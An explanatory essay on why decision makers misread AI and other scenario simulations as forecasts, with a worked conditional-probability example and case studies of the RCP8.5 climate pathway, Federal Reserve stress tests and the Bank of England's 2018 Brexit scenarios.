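# When AI scenario simulations are read as forecasts by decision makers

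## What a scenario claims and what a forecast claims

A scenario simulation works out what would follow if certain assumptions held, but the people who act on the results often take them as statements of what will happen. Oil companies, central banks, armed forces and climate scientists ran such exercises long before language models could produce them.

Suppose an official in a trade ministry asks an AI system to simulate the closure of a strait that carries much of the country's imports. In the simulation, freight rates triple, two car plants stop work, and unemployment reaches 8.6% within a year. At a budget meeting the following week, the official says that unemployment is heading for 8.6%, and a colleague copies the figure into the outlook. The simulation may be a good one, but it estimates unemployment only if the strait closes, and the people at the meeting needed a forecast of what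 unemployment will be.

### The vocabulary

A *scenario* is a description of what would follow if stated assumptions held, with no claim that they will. The assumption on which the result depends is the *condition*, here the closure of the strait. Climate research has the most developed vocabulary for this. *Annex I* (2022), the glossary of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), defines a scenario as a plausible description of how the future may develop, given a consistent set of assumptions about its driving forces, and adds that scenarios are "neither predictions nor forecasts".

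"Plausible" is a weaker claim in that definition than in ordinary speech, where a plausible story is one the listener at least partly believes. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026), a paper on generating scenarios automatically, follows the planning literature in calling a scenario plausible if it can happen, whether or not it is likely, and treats all the scenarios in a set as equally plausible. An author who writes "plausible" to avoid claiming much may therefore claim more than intended.

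A *forecast* states what its author expects to happen, all things considered, ideally with a probability. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Reference Sheet of Climate Adaptation Terms* reproduces IPCC wording that calls a climate forecast an attempt to estimate "the actual evolution of the climate" and notes that such estimates are usually probabilistic.

A *projection* falls between a scenario and a forecast. It is a model's output for a given set of assumptions. In climate work, for example, a model takes an emissions scenario and produces a climate projection. The projection is a forecast only if someone also expects the assumptions to hold. *Mitigation scenarios relevant for policymaking*, an IPCC poster, states that scenarios are not projections. In the ministry, the four pages are the scenario and 8.6% is the projection, which becomes a forecast only when the official unintentionally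 treats it as one.

A *baseline* is the reference case against which analysts compare other scenarios. It need not be the most likely case. The IPCC glossary allows baselines with no climate policies or with the policies already in place. For studies of what caused past warming, it also allows a history known to be false, in which humans emitted no greenhouse gases.

*Severity* is how far the author has deliberately set a scenario from the expected path. The Federal Reserve's *2026 Stress Test Scenarios* (2026), which the US central bank uses to check whether large banks could survive a recession, includes a baseline and a severe case. In the baseline, unemployment drifts down from 4.6% in early 2026 to 4.2% by early 2029. In the "severely adverse" scenario, it climbs from 4.5% to 10% by the third quarter of 2027, while share prices fall about 58%. The Federal Reserve chose the size of that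 climb with the help of published design guides, without estimating how likely a 10% rate is. It doesn't present the baseline as its own forecast either, although that path stays close to the average of surveyed private forecasters. A reader who quotes either 4.2% or 10% as the Federal Reserve's outlook is therefore wrong about whose view it is, though 4.2% is probably a reasonable estimate and 10% is not.

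### What happens to a probability when the condition goes missing

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given that another has happened. For example, the probability of high unemployment given that the strait closes is the share of futures with high unemployment, counting only the futures in which the strait closes.

Suppose the closure (S) has a 10% probability. Unemployment above 8% (O) has a 60% probability if S happens and a 5% probability if it doesn't, since recessions have other causes.

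| | Unemployment above 8% | Unemployment 8% or less | All futures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strait closes | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Strait stays open | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 105 | 895 | 1,000 |

Unemployment passes 8% in 105 of the thousand, so the probability of O is

0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.105, or 10.5%.

A reader who drops the condition believes 60%.

The size of the mistake equals the probability that the condition fails, multiplied by the difference the condition makes to the outcome. Here that is 0.90 × (0.60 − 0.05) = 0.495, the gap between 60% and 10.5%. If the closure were 90% likely, the true figure would be 54.5%, and reading it as 60% would do little harm. A projection therefore becomes closer to a forecast as its assumptions become more likely. The mistake is largest for improbable scenarios that would change the outcome most, which are the ones people most often commission.

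Ignoring the simulation would also be a mistake. Suppose the official had previously thought that a closure had only a 20% chance of pushing unemployment above 8%. The overall probability would then have been 0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.05, or 6.5%. If the simulation deserves trust, learning that the conditional probability is 60% should raise the official's overall estimate from 6.5% to 10.5%. This increase of four percentage points is the *justified update*, the change in belief that the information in the scenario warrants. The 10% probability of the closure itself should not change, because the simulation assumed the closure and so provides no evidence about whether it will happen.

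The example takes the 60% as given, but a real simulation makes it harder to obtain. A single *run* (one execution from start to finish) produces one path and one figure, such as 8.6%. A hundred runs produce a share of runs above 8%, and whether that share is a probability depends on what varied between the runs.

### Three errors

The budget meeting made the error of *dropping the condition*, which means treating the probability of an outcome within a scenario as its probability in the world. Some conditions are harder to notice than a closed strait because they consist of something being absent. The UK government's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* (2025) describes five ways AI might develop by 2030, and it leaves government interventions out of all five so that policymakers can test their own ideas against them. Anyone who quotes one of the five as a forecast has assumed, probably without noticing,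 that governments will do nothing new about AI until 2030.

A reader can also mistake a deliberately severe case for the expected one, even while remembering that it is hypothetical. The reader assumes that a ministry would hardly simulate a closure unless it thought one was coming. In the worked example, this error leaves the 60% unchanged and inflates the 10% probability of closure. If the reader raises that probability to 70%, correct arithmetic gives 0.70 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.05, or 43.5%. The assumption has some basis, since people do tend to study what worries them, but in a stress test the author picks the case for its severity. Pantos (2025), in *Feeling Stressed?*, a review of the tests that UK regulators set for banks and insurers, writes that the cases are usually described as "severe but plausible" and that the tests are meant to measure resilience.

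The remaining error is to treat the spread across a set of scenarios as the full range of uncertainty. Suppose the ministry simulates closures of three, six and twelve months, with unemployment reaching 7.4%, 8.6% and 9.9%. Unemployment could still land outside that range. There is a 90% chance of no closure, and in most of those cases unemployment would probably be below 7.4%. If a closure coincided with a banking crisis, unemployment might exceed 9.9%.

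Real scenario sets have the same gaps. Abdelwahed and colleagues note that a scenario workshop usually produces three to five narratives, so some futures go unexplored. They built software to search much more widely and tried it on shipping routes as of 1 January 2021, allowing up to five events in each narrative. The set for the Suez Canal included the blockage of March 2021 and the diversion of container ships from the Red Sea that began in December 2023. It did not include the factory stoppages of January 2024, which would have surprised a manufacturer who had taken the set as complete.

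A set of scenarios can also span too wide a range. Climate scientists long worked with four standard pathways for greenhouse gases, from drastic cuts to unchecked growth. According to Science Feedback's 2026 explainer *What is RCP8.5?*, emissions have since flattened without falling, and both the highest and the lowest pathway now look unlikely. The outermost scenarios in a set are chosen without a probability in mind, so they don't mark the ends of a confidence interval, the range in which a statistician expects the true value to lie with a stated probability.

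Whatever the psychology behind them, the three errors distort different beliefs, so the right questions can tell them apart in a reader's answers.

### Why anyone makes scenarios

One reason to give decision makers scenarios as well as forecasts is that some harms are worth preparing for even if nobody expects them. A 10% chance that a strait will close can justify a reserve of spare parts, but a ministry has to know what a closure would do before it can decide how large the reserve should be. The standard success story comes from Shell in the early 1970s. Abdelwahed and colleagues recount that the company's planners described a range of futures, from oil producers restricting supply to no crisis at all. Shell had not forecast the embargo, but its leadership had already worked through a disruption when the embargo came in 1973. One case is weak evidence of how often such preparation helps,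 and the same paper describes the evidence that scenario planning cures tunnel vision as mixed.

Scenarios also let people compare policies. An analyst can simulate the same strait closure twice, once with a wage subsidy and once without, and learn something from the difference even if the closure is unlikely and never happens.

Scenarios are also used to test plans. The UK report on AI offers its scenarios as a way to find a "resilient course of action that can withstand a range of future conditions", and the Federal Reserve uses its stress test results in setting how much capital large banks must hold. Testing a plan only against the expected future reveals little, which is why the UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), an update of the earlier set, describes its five scenarios as "plausible and stretching". Stretching here means severe, and choosing scenarios for their severity is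 useful in a test but would bias a forecast.

A UK government case study on its foresight methods calls traditional forecasting insufficient because it relies on past trends and assumes the world will stay broadly the same. That is a little unfair to forecasters, who do put probabilities on breaks in a trend. The better reason for making scenarios is that a plan may need testing against a closure even if the closure is very unlikely.

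### The kinds of AI simulation meant here

"AI simulation" covers at least three different things, and the official's 8.6% could have come out of any of them.

In the simplest kind of AI scenario simulation, a language model writes the scenario as text, and the figures in it need not come from equations. In *Investigating the Perception of the Future in GPT-3, -3.5 and GPT-4*, Kozachek (2023) had three OpenAI models write one-sentence scenarios about Europe between 2030 and 2050, then mixed samples of them with sentences from published foresight reports. Forty-two experts in foresight, AI and language processing rated the sentences blind. They generally could not tell which were which, and on average they rated the human sentences the least human-like. Yet when GPT-3.5 was asked about European ecology in 2030, 2040 and 2050, it produced the same sentence about hydrogen each time. Those models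 are several generations old, and newer ones may well not repeat themselves this way, but telling model sentences from human ones has probably not become easier. A reader therefore cannot judge from the prose how much analysis lies behind a scenario.

In a second kind of simulation, model agents play a game or stand in for a population, and the result emerges from their moves or reactions. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, set three models against one another as leaders of nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a deadline and 75% of its games with one, while Claude Sonnet 4's win rate fell from 100% without a deadline to 33% with one. A win rate quoted without stating whether the games had a deadline would describe neither situation. Payne regards such simulation as a powerful tool for strategic analysis only if researchers calibrate it against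 known patterns of human reasoning.

A simulated population works on the same principle. GovTech Singapore's *Before It Goes Public* describes Echo, a tool in which AI personas draw on transcripts of real focus groups to react to draft government announcements. When Echo was given a plan to co-fund wage increases, the small-business persona objected to the cost, and a "critical intellectual" persona asked what would change once the funding ended. The agency calls these reactions hypotheses and says that treating them as evidence of public opinion misuses the tool.

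Finally, a language model can operate a conventional quantitative simulator, so that the numbers come from equations people can inspect. In *AutoEnergyDesign* (2026), the model edits a configuration file, runs an energy-system simulator and uses the result to decide what to change next. *Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting* (Dubey, Gupta and Agarwal, 2026) connects a small language model to six macroeconomic models of the type economists use to trace how a shock spreads through an economy. At each turn, the language model reads the state of the simulated economy and chooses a policy action, such as a change in monetary policy, and the simulator computes the next period. This guards against advice that sounds sensible but makes no economic sense. The equations can still be wrong, however, and Dubey and colleagues write that their simulators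 are "not an oracle for the real economy".

Sometimes the language model supplies the assumptions as well. *LLM-Assisted Behavioural and Scenario Augmentation for Agent-Based Energy Adoption Models* (2026) starts from a calibrated model of Irish dairy farms deciding whether to install solar panels. Language models help specify conservative, balanced and optimistic versions of the farmers' behaviour, as well as the policies and prices the farmers face. The calibrated model still produces the adoption figures, but they now depend on assumptions that a language model helped write, and a reader who sees only the adoption curve cannot tell.

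## Climate scenarios: how a high-emissions case came to be read as the expected future

RCP8.5 is the highest of climate scientists' four older standard emissions pathways. For about a decade, many researchers, journalists and officials described it as "business as usual", meaning the path the world would take if it did nothing more about climate change. The people who designed the set had picked RCP8.5 from near the top of the published range and had not assigned it a probability. Few other shifts from severe case to expected case are as well documented.

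RCP stands for "representative concentration pathway". The number after it is the pathway's *radiative forcing* in 2100, which is roughly the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other human influences trap, in watts per square metre.

### How the label stuck

Climate models need so much computing power that modelling groups can simulate only a handful of emissions paths. In 2007, scientists preparing the next round of simulations reviewed 324 published scenarios and chose four levels of forcing. They wanted the four to span the literature and to be far enough apart to produce visibly different climate results. They also insisted on an even number, because they worried that readers would treat a middle scenario as the most likely one. Readers came to treat the highest scenario that way instead.

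RCP8.5 was the only one of the four pathways that came from a model run without climate policy. *The high-emissions 'RCP8.5' global warming scenario* (Hausfather, 2019) puts its forcing at about the 90th percentile of the no-policy scenarios available when the pathway was developed. Modellers had written those scenarios to explore different assumptions, so the percentile doesn't mean that the world had a 10% chance of reaching that level or higher. The pathways' designers wrote that "no likelihood or preference is attached" to any of them, and warned readers in 2011 not to interpret the set as forecasts.

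The phrase "business as usual" came from the modellers themselves. Riahi, Rao and colleagues (2011) introduced the pathway in *RCP 8.5*. They assumed a large population, slow income growth, modest technical progress and no climate policy. They subtitled the paper "A scenario of comparatively high greenhouse gas emissions", but in one paragraph they called RCP8.5 "a high-emission business as usual scenario". They meant that it was at the high end of the business-as-usual range, but later users dropped "high-emission". Riahi told Hausfather, "I wished I would have been clearer with what I meant".

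A delay in replacing the RCPs made the problem worse. Modellers had intended them as a stopgap until a fuller set, the shared socioeconomic pathways (SSPs), was ready, but the SSPs came out in 2017, about five years late. Until then, RCP8.5 was the only standard pathway from a run without climate policy. Climate scientists also had a good technical reason to favour RCP8.5, unrelated to how likely it was. Strong warming stands out from natural variation, so effects on crops or coral are easier to detect under RCP8.5 than under a milder pathway.

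The IPCC, whose reports summarise climate research for governments, then gave the label some authority. Its Fifth Assessment Report of 2013 and 2014 compared the four RCPs with the range of baseline scenarios, and only RCP8.5 fell inside that range. The policy researcher Roger Pielke, in *How Could the IPCC Make an Error this Large?*, calls this a major mistake, because in Pielke's view the designers had meant RCP4.5 and RCP6.0 to serve as baselines too. Pielke is right that the designers said RCP6.0 could count as a medium baseline, but they described RCP4.5 as a mitigation scenario, although some no-policy scenarios had emissions about as low. The IPCC could therefore defend its classification. But readers who see only one baseline pathway on a chart, in this case one from the high end, can easily take it as *the* baseline.

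### How far it spread, and what the label hid

Nobody seems to have counted systematically how many studies used RCP8.5 this way. Hausfather writes of "hundreds of different papers" but gives no count. Pielke lists ten places where the IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report, published from 2021, calls it business as usual. The US government's Fourth National Climate Assessment went further and said that emissions were tracking RCP8.5.

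Two research papers show that the "business-as-usual" label could cover different mistakes. One of them, *A framework for experimental scenarios of global change in marine systems*, is about coral reef experiments and describes RCP8.5 as a "business-as-usual" scenario based on the absence of future efforts to cut emissions. This description states the no-policy condition but leaves out that RCP8.5 is a severe case, since most no-policy scenarios had lower emissions.

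*Analyzing climate change impacts on health, energy, water resources, and biodiversity sectors*, a study of South Korea, wrongly describes RCP8.5 as what happens if current carbon dioxide emissions continue, and refers to the "prediction" of that scenario. Emissions that continued at today's level would fall far short of RCP8.5, in which they roughly triple by 2100. The study also compares damage under RCP8.5 with damage under RCP4.5 to predict what climate policy would achieve. The scientists who planned the RCPs had warned against using RCP8.5 as the no-policy reference for the other pathways, because the pathways differ in their assumptions about population, the economy and technology. Some of the difference in damage therefore comes from RCP8.5's larger population. Riahi and colleagues had used a sounder method in 2011, when they kept RCP8.5's assumptions about society fixed and added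 limits on emissions.

The label "business as usual" made two errors easy. A reader could remember that the scenario assumed no climate policy and still mistake an extreme emissions path for the typical one under that assumption. A reader who also forgot the assumption would expect the same path even though governments were already adopting climate policies.

### The dispute over the label

Critics first challenged the scenario's assumption about coal. In 2017, Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi argued that RCP8.5 required an unprecedented five-fold rise in global coal use by the end of the century, which they called "exceptionally unlikely" (McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather, 2026, *Factcheck*). The assumption had seemed less strange in 2011, when coal use had grown by nearly 50% over the previous ten years.

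In January 2020 Hausfather and the climate policy researcher Glen Peters made the argument in *Nature*, asking people to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome. They put warming on the current course at around 3°C, well below the 5°C possible under RCP8.5. They also thought that the label could distort decisions. Holding warming well below 2°C looks exorbitantly expensive to a policymaker who believes the world is heading for 5°C, and much less so to one who starts from 3°C. The worry is reasonable, but they were arguing from the costs and had not measured what policymakers believed. The habit persisted even in a news report on their comment. Scientific American's headline, *The Worst Climate Scenarios May No Longer Be the Most Likely*, implied that the worst scenarios had once been the most likely.

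Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020) defended the pathway in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*. They found that total emissions under RCP8.5 were within 1% of the historical total, and that RCP8.5 was also the best match out to mid-century under current and stated policies. They concluded that it remained useful for estimating physical risk over the next few decades. Climate Matters' *RCP-8.5*, a University of Hamburg blog post on the dispute, also reports their argument that thawing permafrost and forest fires could produce extreme warming even if the coal assumptions were unrealistic.

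The 1% agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds. Peters had already pointed out that every scenario looks on track in its early years, because modellers start them all from the same base year. A running total also changes little when annual emissions rise or fall. Pandemic restrictions lasting to the end of 2020 would have cut emissions by about 4.7 billion tonnes, less than 1% of the total since 2005. Schwalm and colleagues had a fair point about the near term, since a planner sizing flood defences for 2040 can ignore coal use in 2090. But their case for mid-century has held up poorly. According to McSweeney and colleagues, emissions over the past decade have followed RCP4.5 more closely.

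It is odd to defend RCP8.5 on the grounds that it matches real-world emissions. If scenarios carry no likelihoods, as the designers said, a good match doesn't justify using one. Schwalm and colleagues were defending RCP8.5 partly as a forecast to 2050, and a forecast has to be judged against how emissions actually develop.

Pielke, who has written with Ritchie on the misuse of climate scenarios, blames institutions more than individual authors. Pielke argues that researchers should have used a wide range of baselines because nobody can predict emissions, but they "bet the farm" on one instead. Pielke's best example is the Royal Netherlands Meteorological Institute, which prepared projections for an intermediate pathway and then declined to publish them. An official said the institute did not want people to take the intermediate scenario "as a prediction". The official was right about how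 people read scenarios, but withholding the middle case doesn't change that habit, and it leaves readers with only the outer cases to treat as predictions.

In its 2022 report, the IPCC sided with the critics. It kept a role for RCP8.5 and similar scenarios in studying extreme risks, but told authors to stop presenting them as business as usual. The ten uses that Pielke found come from the same round of reports. The IPCC assesses other people's research, and nearly a decade of that research already used the old label, so the inconsistency is less hypocritical than it looks.

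### The 2026 revision and the reverse mistake

In April 2026, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues set out seven new scenarios for the next round of climate modelling in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*. They wrote that the emission levels of SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, "have become implausible", citing the falling cost of renewables, the emergence of climate policy and recent emission trends. By "plausible" they mean having a non-negligible likelihood, a stronger claim than the planners' "could happen". They call plausibility a subjective judgement and give no probabilities. They also dropped many of the lowest emission paths, which recent emissions have exceeded.

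Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, ran the old and new scenario sets through the same simple climate model. The highest new scenario, High, in which governments roll back existing climate policies, gives 3.3°C of warming by 2100, compared with 4.7°C for SSP5-8.5, the highest old scenario.

On 16 May President Trump posted that the United Nations' leading climate body had "just admitted" that its RCP8.5 projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" That body, the IPCC, doesn't produce these scenarios and had made no such admission. *Trump Misrepresents Climate Change Scenarios* (2026), a fact-check from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, describes the change to the scenarios as a regularly scheduled revision that partly reflects the world's progress in moving away from fossil fuels.

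In 2013 the IPCC's best estimate was that the world would be 4.3°C warmer by the last two decades of the century *if* emissions followed RCP8.5. Emissions have since left that path, so the condition will probably not be met. It is a mistake to conclude from this that the projection was wrong, because the change in emissions is not evidence about whether the climate models correctly estimated the effects of RCP8.5. A critic would need evidence that the models miscalculate the response to a given amount of greenhouse gas. Similarly, if the strait in the trade ministry's scenario stays open, that does not show that the 8.6% unemployment figure was miscalculated.

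People who called RCP8.5 business as usual expected its extreme warming to happen. Trump saw that the scenario would not come true and concluded that the projection had failed. Both treated a conditional projection as a forecast, as did some of the press. McSweeney and colleagues quote *The Australian* as reporting that scientists had "quietly scrapped the apocalyptic forecasts". The White House had handled the point better a year earlier. In an executive order of May 2025, it complained that agencies had misused RCP8.5 and correctly noted that scientists had warned against presenting it as a likely outcome.

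Much of that complaint is true. Detlef van Vuuren, who helped design both generations of scenarios, told McSweeney and colleagues that RCP8.5 has "never been a likely outcome", yet much of the literature presented it as likely. *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* estimates the chance that emissions in 2100 exceed those of SSP5-8.5 at well below 1%, although climate researchers disagree about whether to put probabilities on emissions at all.

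The critics are also right that labelling RCP8.5 "business as usual" can exaggerate progress. Expected warming under current policies is about 1.7°C lower than under RCP8.5, but crediting climate policy and clean energy with the whole difference wrongly assumes that the world would otherwise have followed RCP8.5. In *On the death of RCP8.5*, Hausfather, Peters and Forster instead compare the new Medium scenario, at about 2.8°C in their preliminary figures, with the average of the no-policy scenarios, at about 3.5°C. By that comparison, progress accounts for about 0.7°C. The other 1°C was never likely to happen, so progress did not avert it. They add that the true no-policy path is unknowable, so 0.7°C is a rough estimate, though a far better one than 1.7°C.

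Scientists still disagree about how plausible RCP8.5 was at the start. Chris Smith, one of the scientists behind the new scenarios, told McSweeney and colleagues that it "wasn't an implausible future" in 2010, but that the world has since made it implausible. Hausfather and colleagues concede that a tripling of emissions may never have been particularly plausible, though they think a doubling was possible.

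Extreme warming is still possible. Even under the Medium scenario, Hausfather and colleagues find about a 2% chance of 4°C or more by 2100, because the climate may be more sensitive than the central estimate. Under the High scenario, warming could also exceed 4°C by then, according to the World Climate Research Programme's *cmip7 scenarios explainer*. If emissions stay high after 2100, warming in that scenario would by 2150 roughly reach the level that RCP8.5 had projected for the end of the century. Older impact studies can therefore still be useful for understanding a world that hot, even though the date they gave for it now looks too early.

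The new set removes some of the old temptations to read a scenario as a forecast. It has no scenarios without climate policy, and names such as "High" and "Low" replace the codes. But it has an odd number of scenarios, seven, and one is called "Medium". People will surely quote Medium as the forecast, even though van Vuuren and colleagues say it should not be considered a "most likely" scenario. It extends the policies in place in 2025 and reaches 2.9°C in Hausfather's final figures, within the 2.5 to 3°C that van Vuuren gives for the world's present course. Quoting Medium as the forecast will probably be less wrong than quoting RCP8.5 was, but Medium leaves out any later change in policy, and governments are unlikely to keep their policies unchanged for 75 years.

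### What readers of climate graphs understood

The history of RCP8.5 is mostly evidence of what people wrote, which can differ from what they or their readers believed. A reef biologist can write "business as usual" because everyone in the field does, while thinking the scenario unlikely, and an official can read the phrase and discount it. Learning what readers believe requires asking them. Two research teams showed IPCC graphs to the kind of people the IPCC writes for, although neither graph was about RCP8.5.

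McMahon, Stauffacher and Knutti (2015), in *The unseen uncertainties in climate change*, interviewed 43 people for about 50 minutes each. Three were climate scientists, and the other 40 included members of parliament, government administrators, journalists, designers and academics from other fields. The interviewers showed them a well-known graph from the IPCC's 2007 report, with its title and caption. The graph has a coloured line for each of several emissions scenarios, and shading around the lines shows how much climate models disagree. The distance between the lines comes mostly from human choices, while the width of the shading comes mostly from the limits of the science.

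All three climate scientists could tell the two apart, and none of the other 40 clearly could. Many thought each line was a different model. A government administrator said, "I think every colour is a model." The non-experts were educated and could read a graph. On normalised scores, they averaged 0.76 for tasks such as reading off a temperature, but comprehension across the whole sample averaged only 0.29.

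Some participants thought every line on the graph was a model's prediction of the same future, so they took the wide spread as a sign that the models were bad. One Swiss member of parliament concluded that nobody could model the climate with any accuracy. These readers had never noticed, rather than forgotten, that the lines were conditional, and they mistook the part of the spread that governments can influence for scientific error.

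Participants also tended to pick the lowest line as the best available outcome. That line came from an idealised experiment that held greenhouse gas concentrations at their level in 2000, an outcome that was no longer possible.

The researchers recruited a small sample through 129 personal emails, so they rightly decline to generalise to all policymakers. Participants also saw the graph without the rest of the report. Still, 40 out of 40 is a striking result, and people often see graphs without the accompanying report, in a slide or a news story.

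In *When IPCC graphs can foster or bias understanding*, Fischer, van den Broek and colleagues (2020) surveyed a larger and more relevant sample of 110 decision makers from 54 countries, 67 of them in governmental bodies and 43 in non-governmental organisations. They also surveyed 33 junior German diplomats. Everyone answered a multiple-choice question about each of two graphs from the IPCC's 2014 chapter on health, and then said how sure they were of their answers.

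In the first graph, higher values meant greater health effects, and 76% of the decision makers answered correctly. The second showed the time between heat extremes in each region, so a shorter bar meant more frequent heat. Only 41% answered that one correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The diplomats did about the same, with 85% and 46%. Across both groups, 59 of the 143 participants assumed that a taller bar meant more frequent extremes and chose northern Europe, which had the least frequent extremes of the regions offered.

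Only half of the decision makers who were completely certain of their answer about the second graph were right. That graph was also more complex and poorly labelled, so the comparison can't show that the direction of the bars caused the mistakes. Only 11% of those invited completed the survey, so those who did may well have been better at reading these graphs than their colleagues.

Fischer and colleagues also measured beliefs before and after, on a scale from 0 to 100, and found hardly any change. This is only limited reassurance, because one question asked whether heat extremes would increase worldwide by 2050, and a participant who had mixed up Europe and Central America had no reason to answer it differently. The graph question asked about the bars for "scenario A2", an older high-emissions case. Because the question specified the scenario, participants could answer correctly without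 holding any view on whether A2 would happen.

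## Central banks: how stress tests, scenarios and rate guidance were read

The designers of RCP8.5 warned in technical papers that it was not a forecast. Central banks give the same warning about their scenarios in press releases and at press conferences, where reporters are very likely to see it. People have still misread the scenarios, though most of the evidence for this is what reporters and commentators said, and very little of it measures what anyone believed.

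### How a bank stress test works

A stress test estimates how much a bank would lose in a hypothetical recession and whether it would have enough capital left. Capital is roughly the owners' stake in the bank, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Supervisors measure it as a percentage of the bank's assets, counting risky assets more heavily than safe ones.

The Federal Reserve first sets a path for the economy. For 2026 it chose quarterly values for 28 variables, including unemployment, house prices and the dollar's exchange rate against the yen. Its models then estimate each large bank's revenue, expenses and losses along that path for nine quarters, which gives the bank's capital ratio in each quarter. The regulatory minimum is 4.5%, so a bank whose ratio would drop by three percentage points needs to start with at least 7.5%. The Federal Reserve uses the projected drop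 to help set an extra capital requirement for each bank, called the *stress capital buffer*.

A harsher path normally produces a bigger drop, so banks have to hold more capital. The Federal Reserve's *Policy Statement on the Scenario Design Framework for Stress Testing* explains that in the financial crisis of 2007–2009, investors lost confidence in banks whose capital ratios were still above the minimum, because they thought the ratios lagged behind the banks' real condition. Supervisors therefore want a harsh path, so that they know in advance what the ratios would be after a bad recession.

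In the Federal Reserve's 2026 scenario, a recession starts when investors suddenly lose their appetite for risk. The Fed assumed 10% unemployment and falls of 58% in share prices, 30% in house prices and 39% in commercial property prices.

The 10% unemployment rate in the Federal Reserve's severe stress test scenario comes from a rule. Under the *Amendments to Policy Statement on the Scenario Design Framework for Stress Testing* (2019), unemployment in that scenario rises by three to five percentage points, and the Federal Reserve usually assumes a larger rise if unemployment would otherwise stay below 10%. Unemployment rose to 10% in both the 2025 and 2026 scenarios, but the rise was 5.9 points in 2025 and 5.5 in 2026 because actual unemployment was higher in 2026. Anyone who took the size of the rise as a sign of the Federal Reserve's concern would have concluded that it was less worried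 in 2026, even though the job market had weakened.

Other parts of a scenario can indicate what worries its authors. The Federal Reserve adds risks that it considers "salient", which in past years included a severe recession in the euro area and a hard landing in China. A reader can fairly infer that it thought those risks worth checking, but not that it expected them.

The Federal Reserve's standing policy is that its scenarios "should not be regarded as forecasts". In the press release for the 2026 test, the Federal Reserve (2026) added that nobody should interpret them "as predictions of future economic conditions". The 2026 scenarios document repeats the point at least four times.

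### What a pass means

In June the Federal Reserve (2026) reported that all 32 banks in its stress test had stayed above the minimum capital requirement. Their combined capital ratio fell from 12.8% to a low of 11.2%, after nearly $708 billion in hypothetical losses. In *US Banks Ace Fed's 2026 Stress Test*, Daly (2026) wrote that the banks had weathered a "real estate Armageddon", and the article's web title called the test a "Worst-Case Simulation". But the economy shrank by 4.6% in the 2026 scenario, compared with 7.8% in the 2025 one, so the test did not simulate the worst case.

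Passing the stress test means that a bank would keep enough capital if the recession in the scenario happened and the Federal Reserve's models were right. Ignoring these conditions makes readers too confident in the bank, whereas the same mistake with the trade ministry's simulation caused false alarm. Often this does little harm, because a bank that can survive a severe recession can probably survive a milder one of the same kind.

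The Federal Reserve's stress test mostly leaves out liquidity risk, the risk that a bank runs out of cash because depositors or lenders withdraw their money. The Federal Reserve examines that risk in separate exercises, and its policy statement acknowledges that no single tool can cover every threat to a bank. A depositor who reads that a bank "aced" the test and concludes that the bank is safe is assuming that any crisis will resemble the one in the scenario.

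Vigna (2026), in *Stress testing the stress tests*, responded to the same results by asking whether the tests were stressful enough. The question is reasonable when every bank passes, but a perfect pass rate could also mean that the banks hold plenty of capital, which the tests are meant to ensure.

Comparing results from different years can also mislead readers about how much safer banks have become. The combined ratio fell by 1.6 percentage points in 2026, less than in recent years, partly because banks had earned more in 2025. Another part of the improvement came from the scenario, in which interest rates stayed higher than in the previous one and so raised the banks' projected income from lending. The two tests also covered different groups, with 22 banks in 2025 and 32 in 2026.

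Changes in the stress test's hypothetical recession can move a bank's capital requirement from year to year. On 30 September 2026 the Federal Reserve's board voted 6–1 to average results over two years and to seek public comment on its scenarios and models annually (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The averaging will start with the 2028 tests (Levy Economics Institute, 2026, *Smoothing the Stress Test*). The 2026 results did not change any bank's capital buffer because the board had already frozen the buffers until 2027 while it reviewed its models.

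### The Bank of England's Brexit scenarios

On 28 November 2018, four months before Britain was due to leave the European Union, the Bank of England published scenarios for what might follow. A parliamentary committee had asked it to analyse a negotiated partnership and an exit with no deal and no transition period. Most of the questions at that day's press conference were about the worst no-deal scenario, which the Bank called "disorderly".

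The disorderly scenario assumed that several things would go wrong together. Britain and the EU would suddenly impose tariffs and other trade barriers, the EU would refuse to recognise British product standards, and customs posts would struggle for some time. Investors would demand much higher returns for holding British assets. The Bank also assumed, with few precedents, that an economy adjusts faster to losing trade than to gaining it. Under these assumptions, the economy would shrink by 8%, house prices would fall by 30%, and the Bank would raise interest rates to 5.5% to contain inflation.

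In opening remarks recorded in the Bank of England's *Press Conference* (2018), Mark Carney, then the governor, said that by the end of 2023 output would be more than 10% lower than if it had kept growing at its trend rate of May 2016, the month before the referendum. The 8% figure instead measures how far the economy would shrink. Carney called the trend baseline a "mechanical extrapolation", and the Bank did not expect the economy to return to it. A reader who took the 10% as the loss of output from no deal compared with the current outlook would therefore have overstated the loss.

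Carney also told reporters at the start, "These are scenarios not forecasts." In the transcript of the questions, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report Press Conference* (2018), Adam Parsons of Sky News still asked whether Carney was part of "Project Fear", a common nickname for warnings about Brexit, or really thought that the country was "looking at economic catastrophe". He did not mention the possibility that the Bank thought the disorderly exit unlikely and had studied it anyway. Carney replied that the Bank's job was to prepare for the worst.

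Later Anna Isaac of *The Telegraph* asked about "these forecasts which are based on given scenarios", and Carney objected, "You dropped the 'F' word in there". But Isaac had kept the condition, and a forecast based on a given scenario is a reasonable description of a projection. Joel Hills of ITV had earlier asked about the Bank's "growth forecasts" straight after mentioning its scenarios, and Carney thanked him for saying "scenarios". People can evidently call a scenario a forecast while understanding that it is conditional. A count of headlines containing "forecast" would therefore be poor evidence that readers had misunderstood.

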